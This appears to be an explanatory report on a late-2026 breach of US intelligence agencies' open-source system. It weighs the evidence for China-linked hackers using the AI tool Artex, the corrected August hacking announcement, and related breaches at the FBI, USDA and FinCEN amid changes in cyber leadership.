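If the activity ran from 01:00 to 10:00 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference time, it ran from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. These hours are an example, and SpyCloud's actual hours may differ. The table shows the equivalent local times elsewhere in late November.

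| Place | Local time |
|---|---|
| China, Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines | 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. |
| North Korea, South Korea, Japan | 10 a.m. to 7 p.m. |
| Cambodia, Thailand, Vietnam | 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. |
| Moscow | 4 a.m. to 1 p.m. |
| Washington | 8 p.m. to 5 a.m. |

The pattern makes hackers who work normal hours in Moscow less likely. It barely helps distinguish China from North Korea or Cambodia, whose time zones are each one hour from China's, and YAC News reported that one of the criminal users of Artex was in Cambodia. The hours would also suit hackers anywhere who preferred to attack while most of Washington was at home.

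More data could narrow the list. Chinese offices close for about a week at the start of October, and many employees make up for it by working on a nearby weekend. A server that was quiet that week and busy that weekend would point to China much more clearly than daily hours do. SpyCloud would need several weeks of records to see this pattern.

Working hours are also easy to fake for a short time, since a hacker can set a program to start at 9 a.m. in Beijing. Faking them for months is harder because one careless login can expose the deception. With Artex, the type of activity matters too, because an AI agent can work all night. The times of its requests do not show when its operator was awake, but the times when a person logged in to give it instructions would. YAC News refers only to "activity" and does not specify which type.

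A more basic problem with using this study as evidence about the CIA's system is that Constantin and YAC News attribute the server to "the hackers" in stories that cover several breaches, and YAC News does not match it to a particular one. The hackers may have used it against the open-source system, another agency or someone else. Unless they used it against the open-source system, it helps identify who broke into that system only if the same group carried out both attacks.

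Together, the use of Artex, the choice of target and the hackers' working hours make a criminal in Brazil a very unlikely suspect, but they do much less to rule out North Korea. A North Korean state group could have used Artex against a US intelligence network during its own office hours and left much the same evidence. The officials' confidence that China was involved must therefore rest largely on forensic details they did not disclose, or on China's long record of such attacks.

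### What "affiliated" leaves open

YAC News noted that the officials called the hackers China-affiliated but did not say whom they worked for. The term could cover several quite different relationships.

The hackers might be Chinese state employees. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and the People's Liberation Army, the country's armed forces, both employ hackers. If staff of either broke into the system as part of their job, the Chinese government was directly responsible.

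The hackers might instead work for a company that the state directs. A US indictment made public in July 2025 described how the Shanghai State Security Bureau, a regional branch of the Ministry of State Security, directed employees of technology companies to hack American universities and businesses, according to Axios' *Beijing's hackers are playing the long game* (2025). Prosecutors called one of the companies, Shanghai Powerock, "one of many 'enabling' companies", the Daily Herald reported. Axios pointed out that contractors add to China's hacking capacity and help hide the state's role.

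A single contractor can serve several branches of the Chinese state. In 2025, the United States and its allies said in a joint statement that the companies behind a large hacking campaign against telecommunications firms had worked for both military and civilian intelligence, according to the Star Tribune's *'Unrestrained' Chinese cyberattackers may have stolen data from almost every American*. Files leaked in 2024 from another contractor, I-Soon, listed police, intelligence and military organisations as clients. I-Soon's victims included hospitals in Taiwan and political groups run by Tibetan exiles, according to a CNN report carried by KION.

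An FBI official told the Daily Herald that some contractors find an unknown software flaw, scan for any computer that has it, break in, and then try to sell the access. The official said this produces hundreds of victims instead of a few and makes it hard to tell which ones China wanted. If that happened here, the Chinese government may not have chosen the CIA's system as a target, or known about the break-in until someone offered to sell the results.

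In the loosest sense, an "affiliated" hacker might have done government work in the past but been acting alone this time. International law generally holds a state responsible for what private people do if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, so a past contract would not be enough to make the state responsible.

These differences would affect how the United States could respond. It can charge named employees and impose sanctions on a company, but a formal protest to Beijing is stronger with evidence of an order. The officials' statements include no such evidence, so the claim that the Chinese government ordered this breach has much weaker support than the claim that China-linked hackers carried it out.

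### The August announcement and its correction

An accusation in another case three months earlier was more detailed, though part of it was wrong. On 26 August 2026, the Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized internet domains supporting two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. They attributed the platforms to a state-sponsored group called QTFY. The Washington Examiner's *Chinese hackers targeted NASA, Senate, Federal Reserve, and others, Justice Department says* identified QTFY as the Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company. According to YAC News, the department said the company had run hacking platforms for both China's Ministry of State Security and its military since at least 2018.

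The original statement listed the Senate, the Federal Reserve, NASA, the Department of Energy and the Justice Department itself among the hackers' victims, along with health agencies, defence contractors, banks and universities. KSL then ran a Reuters report of "break-ins" under the headline *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*. Kelly (2026) wrote in *US claims Chinese hackers breached Justice Department, Federal Reserve, NASA* that the group had "successfully breached" them.

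Two days later the Justice Department revised its announcement to describe the Senate, the Federal Reserve, NASA and others as "among the targets of QTFY" (Vicens and Satter, 2026, *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese*). A note at the bottom said the edits were meant to reflect the government's allegations accurately. The revised version said the hackers had compromised only some of the targets, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*.

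The new wording does not rule out a breach at any particular agency, because a target may or may not have been a victim. YAC News overstated the correction in December when it wrote that the department had corrected its statement to say the Senate and the Federal Reserve were not breached. The older version also remains in the text of a Washington Examiner article, which says the company "hacked into multiple federal agencies", although the headline uses "targeted".

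The department changed its account of whom the hackers had breached, but it did not withdraw the accusation against the Nanjing company. The November case differs because the breach is well established but the culprit is uncertain. The August error is still a reason for caution, since the prosecutors who wrote that statement had a company's name and two seized domains to work with and still got an important fact wrong. The officials who spoke about the November breach gave no name that anyone could check, and because they spoke anonymously, they would not publish a correction if they were wrong.

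The August case also shows that investigators who trace an attack to a platform may still have to find out which customer used it. CNN reported that the Nanjing company had paying customers. Rouse, a specialist who has long studied how suspected Chinese hackers disguise their traffic, told CNN he had never seen such a "fully self-contained ecosystem". Payment records may help investigators identify the customer, and would be much better evidence than the nationality of a tool's author.

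YAC News mentioned the Nanjing company as an example of a contractor but did not name it as a suspect in the November breach.

### The Chinese Embassy's denial

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese Embassy in Washington, responded to the accusation in a statement to the New York Times. According to Pavithran, he said that China opposed "politically motivated disinformation". According to YAC News, he said that it also opposed "the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China". He also called for international rules on AI and cybersecurity.

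The embassy used similar words in December 2024, after US officials blamed China for breaking into telecommunications companies. A spokesperson told the United States to stop its own cyberattacks and to "refrain from using cyber security to smear and slander China", according to Fortune (2024). YAC News noted similar language in August 2026. The Chinese government routinely denies US accusations of hacking and accuses US spy agencies of the same thing, CTV News reported.

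China's denial does little to show whether the accusation is true. A government that denies every accusation would probably have issued much the same statement whether its own officers had broken in, a contractor had done so without orders, or North Korea was responsible. The passages that Pavithran and YAC News quoted do not mention the open-source system or dispute any of the evidence. China could test part of the American case by helping to trace whoever rented the server that SpyCloud studied, but Liu's reported remarks include no such offer.

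## Was this part of a wider series of breaches, and how did the government respond?

Between 19 and 24 November 2026, news also emerged of breaches at the FBI, the Department of Agriculture and the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. Officials suspect that China-linked hackers used Artex against the FBI and the Department of Agriculture as well as the spy agencies. There is no public evidence that the breaches were part of one planned campaign. The most visible change in the government's cyber leadership, the removal of the president's chief cybersecurity adviser, came five days before the spy agencies' breach became public.

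### The other breaches

The FBI's National Crime Information Center (NCIC) is a database that US police forces use to share records on fugitives, missing people, criminal histories and stolen property. On 20 November, CNN reported a suspected breach of the database, citing two people briefed on the investigation (The Korea Times, *FBI's criminal information database hacked, CNN reports*, 2026). AP confirmed the breach the next day through its own source, but wrote that the scope was unclear (carried by ABC News, *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database*, 2026).

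A foreign intelligence service could use such a database to check whether American police were looking for one of its agents. There are no reports that the hackers did this or copied any records. CyberScoop reported that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, would not discuss the breach, citing the investigation.

The Department of Agriculture (USDA) breach had the clearest effect on the public. A source told ABC News that on Monday 16 November the branch that runs farm programmes sent out notice of a security breach involving its mapping, payment and contracting systems, which it had shut down (*USDA hit with cyberattack*, 2026). DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) made the story public three days later in *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline*, but could not establish who was responsible or whether the hackers had taken data.

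Richard Fordyce, the undersecretary in charge of the branch, called the incident a "cyberthreat" and ruled out a software update. He expected most systems to return within days. By 20 November, the disruption was in its fifth day, and Ryan Marquardt of the Iowa Farmers Union complained to ABC News that it had hit farmers at a busy time for sales, loan repayments and end-of-year accounts.

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions and shares them with law enforcement. On the evening of 24 November, hours after the CIA story broke, FinCEN announced "unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems" and took some of them offline, according to ABC News' *Treasury's FinCEN says 'cybersecurity incident' includes 'unauthorized access' of some systems* (2026). A spokesperson said investigators had found no evidence of a breach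 of FinCEN's databases of bank reports and company owners, Greig reported in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (2026).

Banks' automated batch submissions to FinCEN had been down since 18 November, according to *FinCEN hack* (Constantin, 2026). FinCEN gave affected filers until 30 December to send in reports due on or after 18 November. In its order, FinCEN blamed a service disruption and did not mention hackers. It has not said whether the break-in caused the disruption.

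### Outages that officials said were not attacks

Several large systems failed that month without any known break-in. The National Security Agency's internal classified network was down for days, an outage that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed to software patching, according to AP. A Microsoft outage affected hundreds of millions of users, and a nationwide halt to air travel disrupted more than 18,000 flights, The Korea Times reported. Officials traced the halt to router maintenance.

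Starks nevertheless listed the National Security Agency among the victims of "a series of intrusions affecting U.S. security agencies". This is probably a mistake, because the sentence links to a CyberScoop article about the outages, and another CyberScoop headline that month described a growing consensus that hurried patching of flaws found by AI had helped cause the outages. The agency would have reasons to hide a successful attack, but nobody has offered evidence of one.

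The outages and the breaches may still have a common cause, since AI is finding flaws faster, which raises the risk of both. Constantin wrote that Artex typically tries known flaws that owners have not yet fixed, so agencies that patch slowly are vulnerable to it. But if they rush, they have less time to test each patch and may bring down their own networks.

The officials' explanation does not cover every private company that had problems that month. JPMorgan Chase said hackers attacked its service providers and accessed some customers' personal information.

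| Incident | Was it a break-in? | Who has acknowledged it by name? | Reported link to Artex and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spy agencies' open-source system | Very likely | Nobody | Officials "quite confident" about China; Artex suspected |
| FBI's NCIC | Very likely | President Trump and Clayton, in interviews | Likely, according to officials and experts |
| USDA farm systems | Yes | Undersecretary Fordyce | Likely, according to some officials and experts |
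| FinCEN | Yes | FinCEN, in a public notice | None |
| National Security Agency network | No, according to officials | Clayton | None |
| Grounding of flights | No, according to officials | Clayton, speaking about the outages in general | None |

### One tool, one group or one campaign?

CNN's sources reportedly said on 24 November that the spy agencies' breach did not appear to be related to the FBI's. Ten days later, the New York Times reported that China-linked hackers using Artex had probably attacked the spy agencies, the FBI and USDA.

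The later report deserves more weight because investigators had more time to work. Nobody has explained what changed, and both accounts could be true, since CNN's sources may have meant only that the hackers had not used one network to get into the other.

"Linked" can also mean quite different things:

- **A shared tool.** The hackers used the same program in each breach. Traces in the agencies' logs could show this, but Artex was free and thousands of copies were in circulation.
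- **A shared operator.** The same people ran the program each time. Investigators might find that two break-ins used the same rented server, or that one Artex console held plans for both.
- **A shared campaign.** The break-ins served one plan. The best evidence would be an order or a target list.

The breaches could be part of one campaign even if different people carried them out, since an intelligence agency could assign the FBI's database to one contractor and the spy agencies' system to another. A single hacker could also have carried out both without a plan, by pointing Artex at hundreds of government addresses and breaking into whichever were vulnerable.

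Based on the public evidence, the three breaches probably involved the same tool. Officials named Artex in connection with all three but have not published the traces they found.

The evidence that one team carried out all three breaches is weaker, because "China-linked" describes many separate teams. If four such teams were equally active and chose their targets independently, the chance that one team carried out all three would be one in 16. But the officials' remark about several intrusions in quick succession suggests that they had one group in mind.

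Even the claim that China-linked hackers were behind all three breaches is less certain than the same claim about any one of them. If the probability were 85% for the spy agencies' system and 70% each for the FBI and USDA, and the three judgements were independent, the probability that all were right would be 42%. The judgements probably rest on some of the same evidence, which would make the combined probability higher, but it could not exceed 70%.

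No public evidence establishes that the breaches were part of one campaign. A police database and an intelligence research network are obvious targets for spies, but a system for paying farmers is much less obvious. Its breach would make more sense if the hackers were taking whatever they could get, a possibility the New York Times did not rule out.

The timing of the breaches might help show whether they were connected, but it has not been established. Fox News' sources said the CIA, the ODNI and the FBI were breached on the same day. The Independent, as relayed by Inquisitr, wrote that the CIA breach came shortly after the FBI breach. Breaches on the same day would hint at coordination, although an automated tool could also get into several agencies in a day without any plan.

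There is even less reason to include FinCEN. Otto (2026) reported in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* that it was unclear whether its breach was related to the one at the spy agencies. He wrote that the CIA and the ODNI discovered their breach on 24 November, the day FinCEN announced its own, but that was the day the press reported the spy agencies' breach. Greig pointed out that Chinese state-backed groups had been accused of breaching the Treasury in 2024 and 2025. That history makes China a reasonable suspect, but it is not evidence about this break-in.

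### The change of cyber director

The national cyber director is the president's top adviser on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across the federal government. Sean Cairncross's departure from the post became public on 19 November, after a week of outages.

People close to the decision disagreed about whether Cairncross left voluntarily or was forced out. Two sources told Axios that the parting was amicable. Two White House officials told it that Stephen Miller, the president's new chief of staff, had forced him out, and one said Cairncross "lacked the strong cyber credentials to perform the job", according to Hanson (2026), in *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*. The headline of Combs (2026), *Trump didn't think fired US cyber director Sean Cairncross was 'good enough'*, attributes the decision to the president's own opinion of him. Cairncross's lack of formal cybersecurity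 experience was already known when Trump nominated him.

Two of Axios's sources said the White House wanted time to get a successor confirmed before January. Democrats won control of the Senate on 3 November, so the president's nominees will need Democratic votes from January.

None of these explanations mentions the breach of the open-source system. The agencies have not said when they found the breach, so the White House may already have known about it, but there is no evidence that it influenced the decision.

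Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the next director. According to early reports, she would take over immediately as acting director. By the evening of 22 November, the plan had changed, and Clayton would run the office until the Senate confirmed Davies, who would serve as his senior adviser in the meantime (Isenstadt and Curi, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*, 2026).

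Clayton became director of national intelligence in August and later also became the president's AI "czar", coordinating the government's approach to AI. He was given a third job, coordinating the government's cyber policy, two days before the public learned of a breach affecting his own office. Holding all three jobs could speed up the response, since he can get information from the intelligence agencies and act on it across the government. It also gives him an interest in how serious the breach appears. An outside review would be more credible than his own assurance, but nobody has announced one.

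### Reassurance from Clayton and Trump

Clayton appeared on three television programmes on the morning of 22 November. He told CNN viewers to expect more "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service" as agencies and businesses modernised their systems. On ABC he said the outages were neither coordinated nor the work of a foreign state.

Isenstadt and Curi wrote that he declined to discuss the reported attacks on the FBI and USDA. According to The Straits Times, however, he told ABC that the FBI had "an incident" and was "dealing with it in the ordinary course". He added that such incidents had long been part of American life. He made these remarks before the spy agencies' breach became public.

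Clayton was right that breaches are common. Greig listed cyberattacks in 2026 on the departments of Defense, Transportation and Justice, and on the federal bankruptcy courts. But current and former intelligence officials told the New York Times that they were more worried than usual because several agencies had detected intrusions within a short time.

Trump was slightly less reassuring about the FBI breach. "I don't like that," he told Fox News on 21 November, then added, without elaborating, that "maybe we'll learn things that we would have never learned otherwise".

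White House spokesperson Liz Huston said the president had made cybersecurity a top priority, and pointed to Davies's nomination and the Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton leads. The White House also said it was reorganising how it makes and carries out cyber policy, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

### Congress, CISA and the critics

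The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and the country's essential services, joined the FBI in investigating the FinCEN breach. CISA declined to comment when Reuters asked about the New York Times report of 4 December.

The agency was in a weak position. It had lost many staff to buyouts and layoffs early in Trump's second term and had not had a Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agency was trying to rebuild. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said that about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance and that he planned at least 600 more hires.

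Trump's nominee to run CISA, Mike LoSapio, was the top security executive at the data analysis company Palantir. He faced opposition from both parties. Among Democrats, Senator Richard Blumenthal thought he lacked the necessary independence, and Senator Elissa Slotkin said he had failed to make the case for more resources. A CISA spokesperson praised his technical expertise and experience.

One former official told Sabin that because of constant turnover "we have no cyber leadership team in place". Another feared that the administration would leave companies to explain cyber problems to the public. Sabin published these comments about three hours before the New York Times broke the CIA story, so the officials were reacting to the outages and earlier breaches.

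Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, responded to the New York Times' December report by calling the news "a call to action" and urging the administration to rebuild CISA, AsiaOne reported. By 6 December, there was no sign of a public congressional hearing devoted to the spy agencies' breach or a bill responding to it.

The critics have good evidence of vacancies and staff losses but have not shown that these caused any of the breaches. Cairncross was still in office when USDA shut down its farm systems, so his removal cannot explain that break-in. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, reported on 19 November that USDA had limited resources for cybersecurity work with the food industry and had not rehearsed since 2024 how it would respond to an attack on the sector. This gives the critics some support, but only indirectly, because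 the report covered help for farms and food companies, not the security of the department's own computers.

A stronger CISA could have done more for USDA and FinCEN than for the CIA, because it can order civilian departments to fix security flaws but has no such power over intelligence agencies' own systems. If poor maintenance let the hackers into the open-source network, the agencies that ran it and the intelligence officials who set their security rules would be mainly responsible.
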